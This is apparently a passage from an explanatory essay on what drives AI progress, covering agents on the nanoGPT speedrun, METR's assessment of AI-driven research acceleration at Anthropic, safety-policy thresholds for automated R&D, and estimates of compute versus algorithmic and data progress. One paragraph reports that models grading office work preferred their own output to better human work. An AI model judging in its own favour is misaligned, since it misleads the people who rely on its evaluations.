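In May the company Prime Intellect let AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic work for two weeks on a related contest. Entrants try to reach the target in fewer training steps, mainly by changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the number of steps to 2,930, beating the human baseline of 2,990. The agents were good at sweeping through hyperparameters but weak at coming up with new ideas, and they relied on earlier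 human records. In July, METR (2026) estimated only small returns from more than $10,000 of agent runs on the speedrun.

The agents improved quickly, but so did the human record. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 later runs by 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closed 82% of the gap to the human record. This implies that the record had fallen to about 2,600 steps. Opus 5 came second and closed 54%, so a better model made a large difference. Agents that can run whole research projects would go well beyond AutoML, because they could also choose the research question.

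### When the leaders stop publishing

The companies with the best models now publish much less about how they build them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used to train it. If these companies read everyone else's work and publish little of their own, sharing mostly helps followers catch up and can't be what drives progress at the frontier.

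Donoho predicted this but expected it to be temporary. He thought the open research community would narrow the gap, and he argued that training costs couldn't rise another hundredfold, so the large companies would soon lose their advantage. Open-weight models have stayed within about a year of the best closed ones. But progress at the frontier has been faster since 2024, led by companies that keep most of their methods secret. This counts against the claim that open sharing is the main driver of progress.

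Donoho's argument holds up better if the sharing can happen inside a company. Thousands of employees at Google or OpenAI use the same code, data and internal tests, and can rerun a colleague's experiment more easily than most academics can. Each company is then a private version of his research exchange, with far more chips than the public one.

How much AI developers lose through secrecy depends on how much their findings overlap. Suppose five developers each find ten improvements a year, and each improvement is a compute multiplier of 1.05. A developer that uses only its own ten becomes 1.05¹⁰, or 1.6 times, as efficient. If all 50 improvements are different and the developers share them, each becomes 11.5 times as efficient. If all five find the same ten, sharing makes none of them more efficient, though it would have saved four-fifths of the work. The actual overlap must be somewhere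 between these extremes, but outsiders can't see enough of the companies' research to say where.

A developer that published all its methods immediately would lose the lead its investors are paying for, and would find it harder to raise money for the next round of experiments. Academic researchers don't need that lead, but they can rarely afford to test an idea at full scale.

The leading companies still benefit from public work. They can use PyTorch, a better optimiser from a hobbyists' contest and the efficiency methods in DeepSeek's papers, and each saving is worth more to them because their training runs are larger. A method that makes training 10% cheaper saves $100,000 on a $1 million run and $100 million on a $1 billion run. Public research can therefore speed up progress at the frontier even when the leading companies contribute little to that research.

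That depends on someone continuing to publish, and much of the most useful open work now comes from Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some of these companies' newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

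## The case that AI systems are becoming the main driver

AlphaEvolve and the speedrun agents worked on problems that people had chosen, and a computer could score their solutions. Inside frontier companies, AI agents now do more of the research process, including writing the code for an experiment, running it, working out why it failed and suggesting what to try next. People who see AI as the main driver think these agents already do enough of the research to set the pace of progress. They expect the agents' share to keep growing because each new model is better at research than the last.

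Their argument starts with the other inputs, which change slowly. Companies can't quickly find many more experienced researchers, and training compute has grown at roughly the same rate since 2020. If models start to improve twice as fast anyway, something new must be contributing, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published its own measures and let METR study its internal data.

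### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% without taking up any human time, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time. The percentage also doesn't show whether Claude led the important projects or the routine ones.

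Models may also be lenient judges of other models. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work in November, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. But deciding who led a project is a different kind of judgement, and leniency alone would hardly explain such a large rise in six months.

The other well-known figure comes from Anthropic's October securities filing, in which the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure who wrote the code and how much, but not the work of deciding what to build and checking the result, which engineers increasingly do instead of writing code line by line. They also cover all the company's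 code, so some of the increase may have gone into products and not research.

Anthropic's internal tests come closer to measuring research ability. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

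Anthropic also tested research judgement by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a much smaller improvement than in the coding tests, but choosing the next step is closer to what a senior researcher does.

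### From more code to faster researchers

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become from how much code they produced. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If research output depends on code and on everything else with exponents of one half, the gain is

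$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and reading results. At zero, code can't replace other work at all, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily it can. Kwa found that the answer barely changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

An eightfold rise in code output implies roughly the same overall gain whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, faster coding leads them to spend less time on it. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast to raise code output eightfold, and that speedup would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day on it, and coding only has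 to be about five times as fast.

Unfortunately, this works only because the increase happened to be close to eightfold. With the third quarter's 45-fold increase, the same model gives very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain per researcher if code rises 8-fold | Gain per researcher if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

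The lowest of the 45-fold results would require AI to make coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The highest may also be wrong, because the model gives a line of code the same value as before AI.

Kwa gives two good reasons to doubt that. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers with access to AI wrote more lines for the same kind of task, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Dividing by that factor reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. Kwa's best guess in July was a gain of about 2.5. Anthropic also cautions that its count of code overstates the gain in productivity.

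### How much faster researchers think they are

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold increase from the models they use internally, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

It is unclear what people mean by such answers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a strict definition. Under this definition, AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy with no AI and a technical staff who do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level.

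People are also poor at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That error was large, though it may not run in the same direction for Anthropic's staff, who have far more practice with tools that have improved enormously since then. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

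A METR (2026) survey published the same month shows how much the wording of the question matters. Participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the extra speed presumably goes into tasks that weren't worth doing before. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

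METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that avoids the problem of self-reports. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone spent eight hours trying to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Replacing one AI model with a newer one produced a gain of 1.8, and the gain over working without AI could be larger. The result comes from one task with a clear measure of success, where AI is likely to help most. Still, it makes the larger estimates more believable than surveys alone could.

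### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude models, mostly to analyse data.

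METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to judge success. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

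The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

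Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced the Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate.

A one-off jump would be weaker evidence for AI as a driver, because it could come from a single decision, such as training a much larger model. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, combined with a rate of progress 1.63 times the earlier one, fits it well. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less than in METR's main estimate.

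METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply moved to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

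Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public version. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it would probably not settle the matter. The figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders who had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

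Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of its August risk report, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version put the central estimate only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

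A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

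Many close observers had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This counts slightly in favour of METR's result, since the team wasn't trying to confirm what it already believed.

### Why doubled progress might need ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because research labour is only one of several inputs to progress. If the other inputs keep growing at their old rates, any speed-up in progress has to come entirely from labour.

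In the earlier example, training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold in a year. Training compute would still grow fivefold, so software would have to improve 45-fold instead of threefold, which is about 3.5 times as many doublings a year. If software normally improves sixfold a year, it would need 2.9 times as many doublings. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

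Software progress also depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If both have an exponent of one half and experiment compute grows as before, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so progress two to three times as fast needs four to nine times the labour.

Cotra's last step raises the required gain further. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. Growth in hiring and chips was enough to offset this at the old pace but isn't at the new one, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress from slowing again. Cotra estimates that after several months the gain must be around tenfold, but stresses that it could be much more or much less. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

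Tenfold labour here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up however many people it hired.

The estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but it is very sensitive to METR's number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software progress needs to be 1.8 to 2 times as fast, and the labour needed falls to three to four times the old amount, before allowing for harder ideas. The estimate also depends on the exponents used for labour and experiment compute. Greenblatt's values of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower Cotra's range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4.

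The inference is sound if its assumptions are right, and it shows convincingly that a modest rise in the overall pace can hide a much larger change in how research gets done. The tenfold figure is much less secure, because it depends mainly on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend.

### The extra chips behind the extra ideas

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that some of the credit for faster progress should go to added chips, not only to AI. If AI lets researchers devise and program many more experiments, the chips to run them become more valuable, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to add experiment compute as well.

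Using Greenblatt's exponents, the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company responds by using four times as much experiment compute, the pace of progress rises fourfold. The labour gain alone would have raised it by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the extra compute alone by 4^0.45, or 1.9. Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives labour 55% and compute 45%.

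METR's 80% then splits into 44% for AI and 36% for the added compute, while other causes still account for the remaining 20%. By this split, AI is the largest single contributor but no longer explains most of the acceleration.

METR's public findings don't rule this out. They exclude faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. METR also foresaw no serious shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, as one would expect if Anthropic can add more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes Anthropic researchers who describe the change in similar terms. One says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another reports being limited only by ideas and compute, and "no longer bottlenecked on code".

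The reply rests on the assumption that each additional unit of compute costs Anthropic as much as the last. A company should keep adding chips until the next one costs as much as the progress it brings is worth. If labour becomes four times as productive and chips stay at the same price, the company should use four times as much compute. Tadepalli accepts that the assumption is probably false. Extra compute has to come from new purchases, or from chips that would otherwise train final models or serve customers, and both sources can become more expensive as a company takes more.

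AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an additional unit of experiment compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. In the example above, Anthropic would then add only about 50% more compute in response to a fourfold gain in labour. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a frontier company would adjust so little over a year.

Anthropic's accounts partly support both sides. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost only about a quarter as much as research computing, so moving all the customers' chips to research would have increased research compute by about a quarter. Most of the increase in research compute had to come from new chips or from the final training runs, which suggests that costs could rise steeply. But the company was spending at a higher annual rate on research computing alone than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.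 Research compute was clearly growing, but the public figures don't show whether it grew faster than it would have without AI.

If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's labour estimate is also too high. With exponents that add up to one, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times faster takes only 2.5 to 3 times as much labour, provided that experiment compute rises by the same factor above its old path. That multiple is close to Kwa's estimate for July and far below the twelvefold gain that staff report.

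The reply also weakens the conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the strictest theories of compute shortages must be wrong. Davidson argues that extra labour has already doubled the pace without running into such a shortage, but if the company added compute at the same time, the doubling is a much weaker test of those theories.

The split between AI and compute depends partly on how one assigns credit. Anthropic would have had little use for so many more experiments without AI to help run them, so one could credit AI with the whole 80%, as METR may have done. But the distinction matters in practice, because a company in the fourfold example that couldn't get more experiment compute would speed up only 2.1-fold. Tadepalli therefore thinks limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow AI development.

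### How much of the total pace is due to AI

Even METR's 80% is AI's share of the *acceleration*, and much of today's progress would have happened at the old pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, which is 38% of the current pace. The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates.

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the acceleration | AI's share of the current pace |
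|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% (METR) | 38% |
| 1.9 | 44% (Tadepalli) | 21% |
| 1.4 | 80% (METR) | 23% |
| 1.4 | 44% (Tadepalli) | 13% |

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration to 1.9 times the earlier pace, it would account for no more than 47% of progress. On these figures, AI is already an important driver at Anthropic but doesn't yet account for most of the progress there.

A supporter could object that if ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI would deserve credit for preventing that too. This is fair, but nobody knows how large the slowdown would have been. The better argument for the view is the direction of change. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, the data behind it cover only a few months,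 and the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

It is also unclear how well Anthropic represents the field. A figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with other companies having sped up less or later, but METR's two explanations could also account for the gap.

### Tasks without a clear answer

All these estimates of acceleration depend on benchmarks, which mostly contain well-specified tasks. Hong describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own office work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A measure that doesn't show this 17-point gap could also give a wrong estimate of how quickly models are becoming better researchers.

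On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These are weaknesses in choosing what to do and judging what the results mean, and Prime Intellect's agents had a similar problem in the speedrun. Similarly, Anthropic wrote of its own acceleration in April that the gains were concentrated "in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

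The test doesn't refute the claim that AI speeds up research. Epoch AI asked whether a model could do an employee's work to an employee's standard, whereas Anthropic's researchers direct their agents, throw away bad results and supply the judgement that the models lack. An assistant whose work is 80% as good as a colleague's can save a lot of time if someone competent checks it. Two of the Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the weakness varies with the kind of work.

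AI research may also need less open-ended judgement than most office work. A researcher looking for a training method that uses less compute can train a small model with each candidate and see which one reaches a given loss with the fewest operations. Agents can run this well-specified task thousands of times. Faster progress on such tasks should therefore reduce the compute needed for training, even if the agents are bad at choosing research questions.

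It is less clear that this would produce something like the Transformer or the first reasoning models, where someone had to choose a direction before any score could show it was worthwhile. If such ideas supply a large part of long-run progress, the supply of people with good judgement will continue to limit the pace, and AI will mainly let them test their ideas sooner. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test of choosing the next step suggests that models' judgement is improving too, but the test only covered choices within existing projects.

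## How much of the gain comes from computing power, and how much from better methods and data?

The answer determines how much credit belongs to those who pay for the chips and how much to researchers and their tools. Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute, but they have to infer software progress from how capable the model is for the compute used to train it. Their estimates of that progress differ enormously.

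### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method picks a fixed score and tracks the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among ten major developers, the first model to reach that score, in January 2023, took about 10^23.1 operations. The smallest one in data up to March 2025 took 10^21.4. The compute needed had therefore fallen by a factor of

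$$10^{23.1 - 21.4} = 10^{1.7} \approx 50$$

or about sixfold a year.

This method is weak because each result depends on one or two models. When Mertens and colleagues add small developers, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold, or about sixtyfold a year. A small developer can reach a given score with very little compute by distilling a larger model, whose compute isn't counted. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho mentions similar trend lines that imply 30,000-fold progress a year, which is obviously an artefact of having so few data points.

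The other method fits a formula to many models at once. A simple version is

$$\text{capability} = a + b \log_{10} C + g\,t$$

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The fit finds b, the points a model gains from ten times as much compute, and g, the points it gains from coming out a year later with the same compute. Suppose b is 10 and g is 5. A year of better methods is then worth half of a tenfold increase in compute on the logarithmic scale, and software progress is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2-fold a year.

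This method uses all the data, but separating the two causes is difficult because newer models have usually also used more compute. The estimate therefore depends heavily on exceptions, such as small new models. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. The fit overstates the contribution of compute if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, and understates it if small developers are more efficient. Ho accepts that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated.

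### Estimates from twofold to fiftyfold a year

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language-model training had doubled every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, or about 22,000-fold by 2023. The December 2025 analysis behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimated about sixfold a year. In 2026, Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

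If training compute grows fivefold a year, these rates lead to very different answers about what drives progress:

| Software progress per year | Training compute's share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's range) | 70% |
| 2.8-fold (2024 estimate) | 61% |
| 6-fold (2025 estimate) | 47% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 41% |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's range) | 29% |

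Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around three- or fourfold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them and argues that they measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Two measure the compute needed to train a model. The third measures the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers distil large models into small ones.

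Direct comparisons between models at least rule out very slow progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates from OpenAI's models that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

The higher estimates are hard to trace to specific inventions. If training had become ten times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are Transformers, and the changes between them don't look nearly large enough to explain that. Ho thinks that better data explains much of the difference, and that some older inventions became more useful as training runs grew.

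### The evidence that computing power dominates

Mertens and colleagues make the best statistical case for computing power. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and allowed each major developer its own level of efficiency, which avoids one of the problems above. Their formula predicts the odds that a model answers an MMLU-Pro question correctly. Ten times as much compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2, so a model that gets half the questions right would improve to 69%.

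Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of this period, which by the same formula doubles the odds. But the compute behind the highest-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, which multiplies the odds by about 19. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

Efficiency varied far more among smaller models. After adjusting for compute and date, the study found that Microsoft used its compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as they were. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained largely on text written by other models, so some of its advantage probably came from compute the study didn't count. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th,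 so a developer's general know-how can't explain most of the variation.

The figure of 80 to 90% depends heavily on which models represent the frontier. For the first period, the study uses Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Training compute at the frontier usually grows fivefold a year, which would be about 50-fold over the whole period rather than 5,000-fold. The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods equals roughly 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year alongside it, compute would account for only 56% of the combined gain.

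The result also depends on the test. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared methods improved 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Some developers probably trained specifically for mathematics, which a formula based on total compute wouldn't show.

### Inventions that become more valuable with scale

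Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold estimate. They started with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and must store any information for later use in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access earlier tokens directly.

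The researchers trained small models with and without each of several modern components, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9, presumably because some components solve the same problems. Even after allowing for other inventions and better data, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

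Much of the missing gain appeared in larger models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) Increasing the training compute 30-fold made the Transformer's advantage nearly four times as large.

The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of compute, C^−α, and α is larger for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

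$$\text{efficiency gain} \propto C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}$$

where α_T is the Transformer's exponent and α_L is the LSTM's. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. The measurements imply that it grows roughly as C^0.4.

This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. An LSTM would need 870 times the original compute to do as well. If the developer buys the chips before changing the design, the chips contribute 30-fold and the design 29-fold, so each gets about half the credit. If it changes the design first, the design contributes 7.9-fold and the chips 110-fold, which gives the chips 69% of the credit. Neither order is more correct, because the extra chips and the new design each increase the other's benefit.

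The other invention whose benefit grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use about 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they used to test it. The old rule wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more as runs grew.

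Gundlach and colleagues extended these patterns to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 10²² operations. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes in the study contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

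On these figures, a developer can appear to make rapid software progress without inventing anything. If it keeps using the same kind of Transformer while its training compute grows about fourfold a year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs keeps widening. Its efficiency doesn't rise relative to an ordinary Transformer from the year before.

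The 3,360-fold total is much less certain than the small experiments behind it, because the researchers trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and extended the trend by about five powers of ten. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. The trend does get some support from an earlier estimate of a 60-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, which is reasonably close to the 77-fold gain it implies. There is good evidence that some inventions gain value with scale, but the Transformer's exact share of the total remains uncertain.

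### How much better data explains

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different training texts, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain comes from better data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now remove low-quality text, choose the mix of subjects carefully and add large amounts of text written by other models. They also spend heavily on this work. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, according to Ho's essay.

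Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of better methods from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss on a single test isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks.

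Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the better text accounts for about two-thirds of the combined 44-fold gain. The two improvements were mostly independent, so the new text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

The experiment began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the move to Transformers, the largest design change in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The combined gain was only about 1.9-fold a year. So either the higher estimates are wrong, or they reflect something that a small experiment with public methods misses, such as secret methods, larger scale or reinforcement learning.

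Clean data may matter less for frontier models. A small model can't store much, so every poor page it trains on wastes some of its capacity. A large model has room for more, and strict filtering can leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Patel and Han also point out that many design changes were valuable mainly because they allowed much larger training runs without crashes or running out of memory. Measuring the saving at a small scale misses that benefit entirely.

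Even if data explains most software progress, money may still matter as much as ideas. Developers have to pay people to write and check examples, and generating synthetic text takes compute. DistilBERT, for example, couldn't have been trained with so little compute if BERT hadn't already been trained. A frontier developer with more chips can produce more synthetic data, even if its final training run doesn't get any larger. Part of what analysts record as software progress therefore comes from compute used earlier.

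### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

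At least one Claude model beat everything available in 2025 with less than a fifth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, if Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 is right. Some of that difference may reflect the two companies' relative efficiency rather than progress across the field. But the difference is very hard to explain if training compute accounts for 80 to 90% of progress.

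According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But a reply in the same thread notes that the word "most" in the statement means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The figure also covers individual training runs, so it presumably excludes compute used to generate training data or test ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

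Anthropic also has reasons to stress its efficiency. It believes that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and it wants regulators to look beyond the size of training runs. But the disclosure gives competitors useful information, and the lower regulatory threshold that Anthropic supports would probably cover more of its own models. A false compute figure would be risky for a listed company, so this specific statement deserves more trust than the general claim that algorithms have dominated.

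Other figures released with it show how much capability can improve without a better pretrained model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

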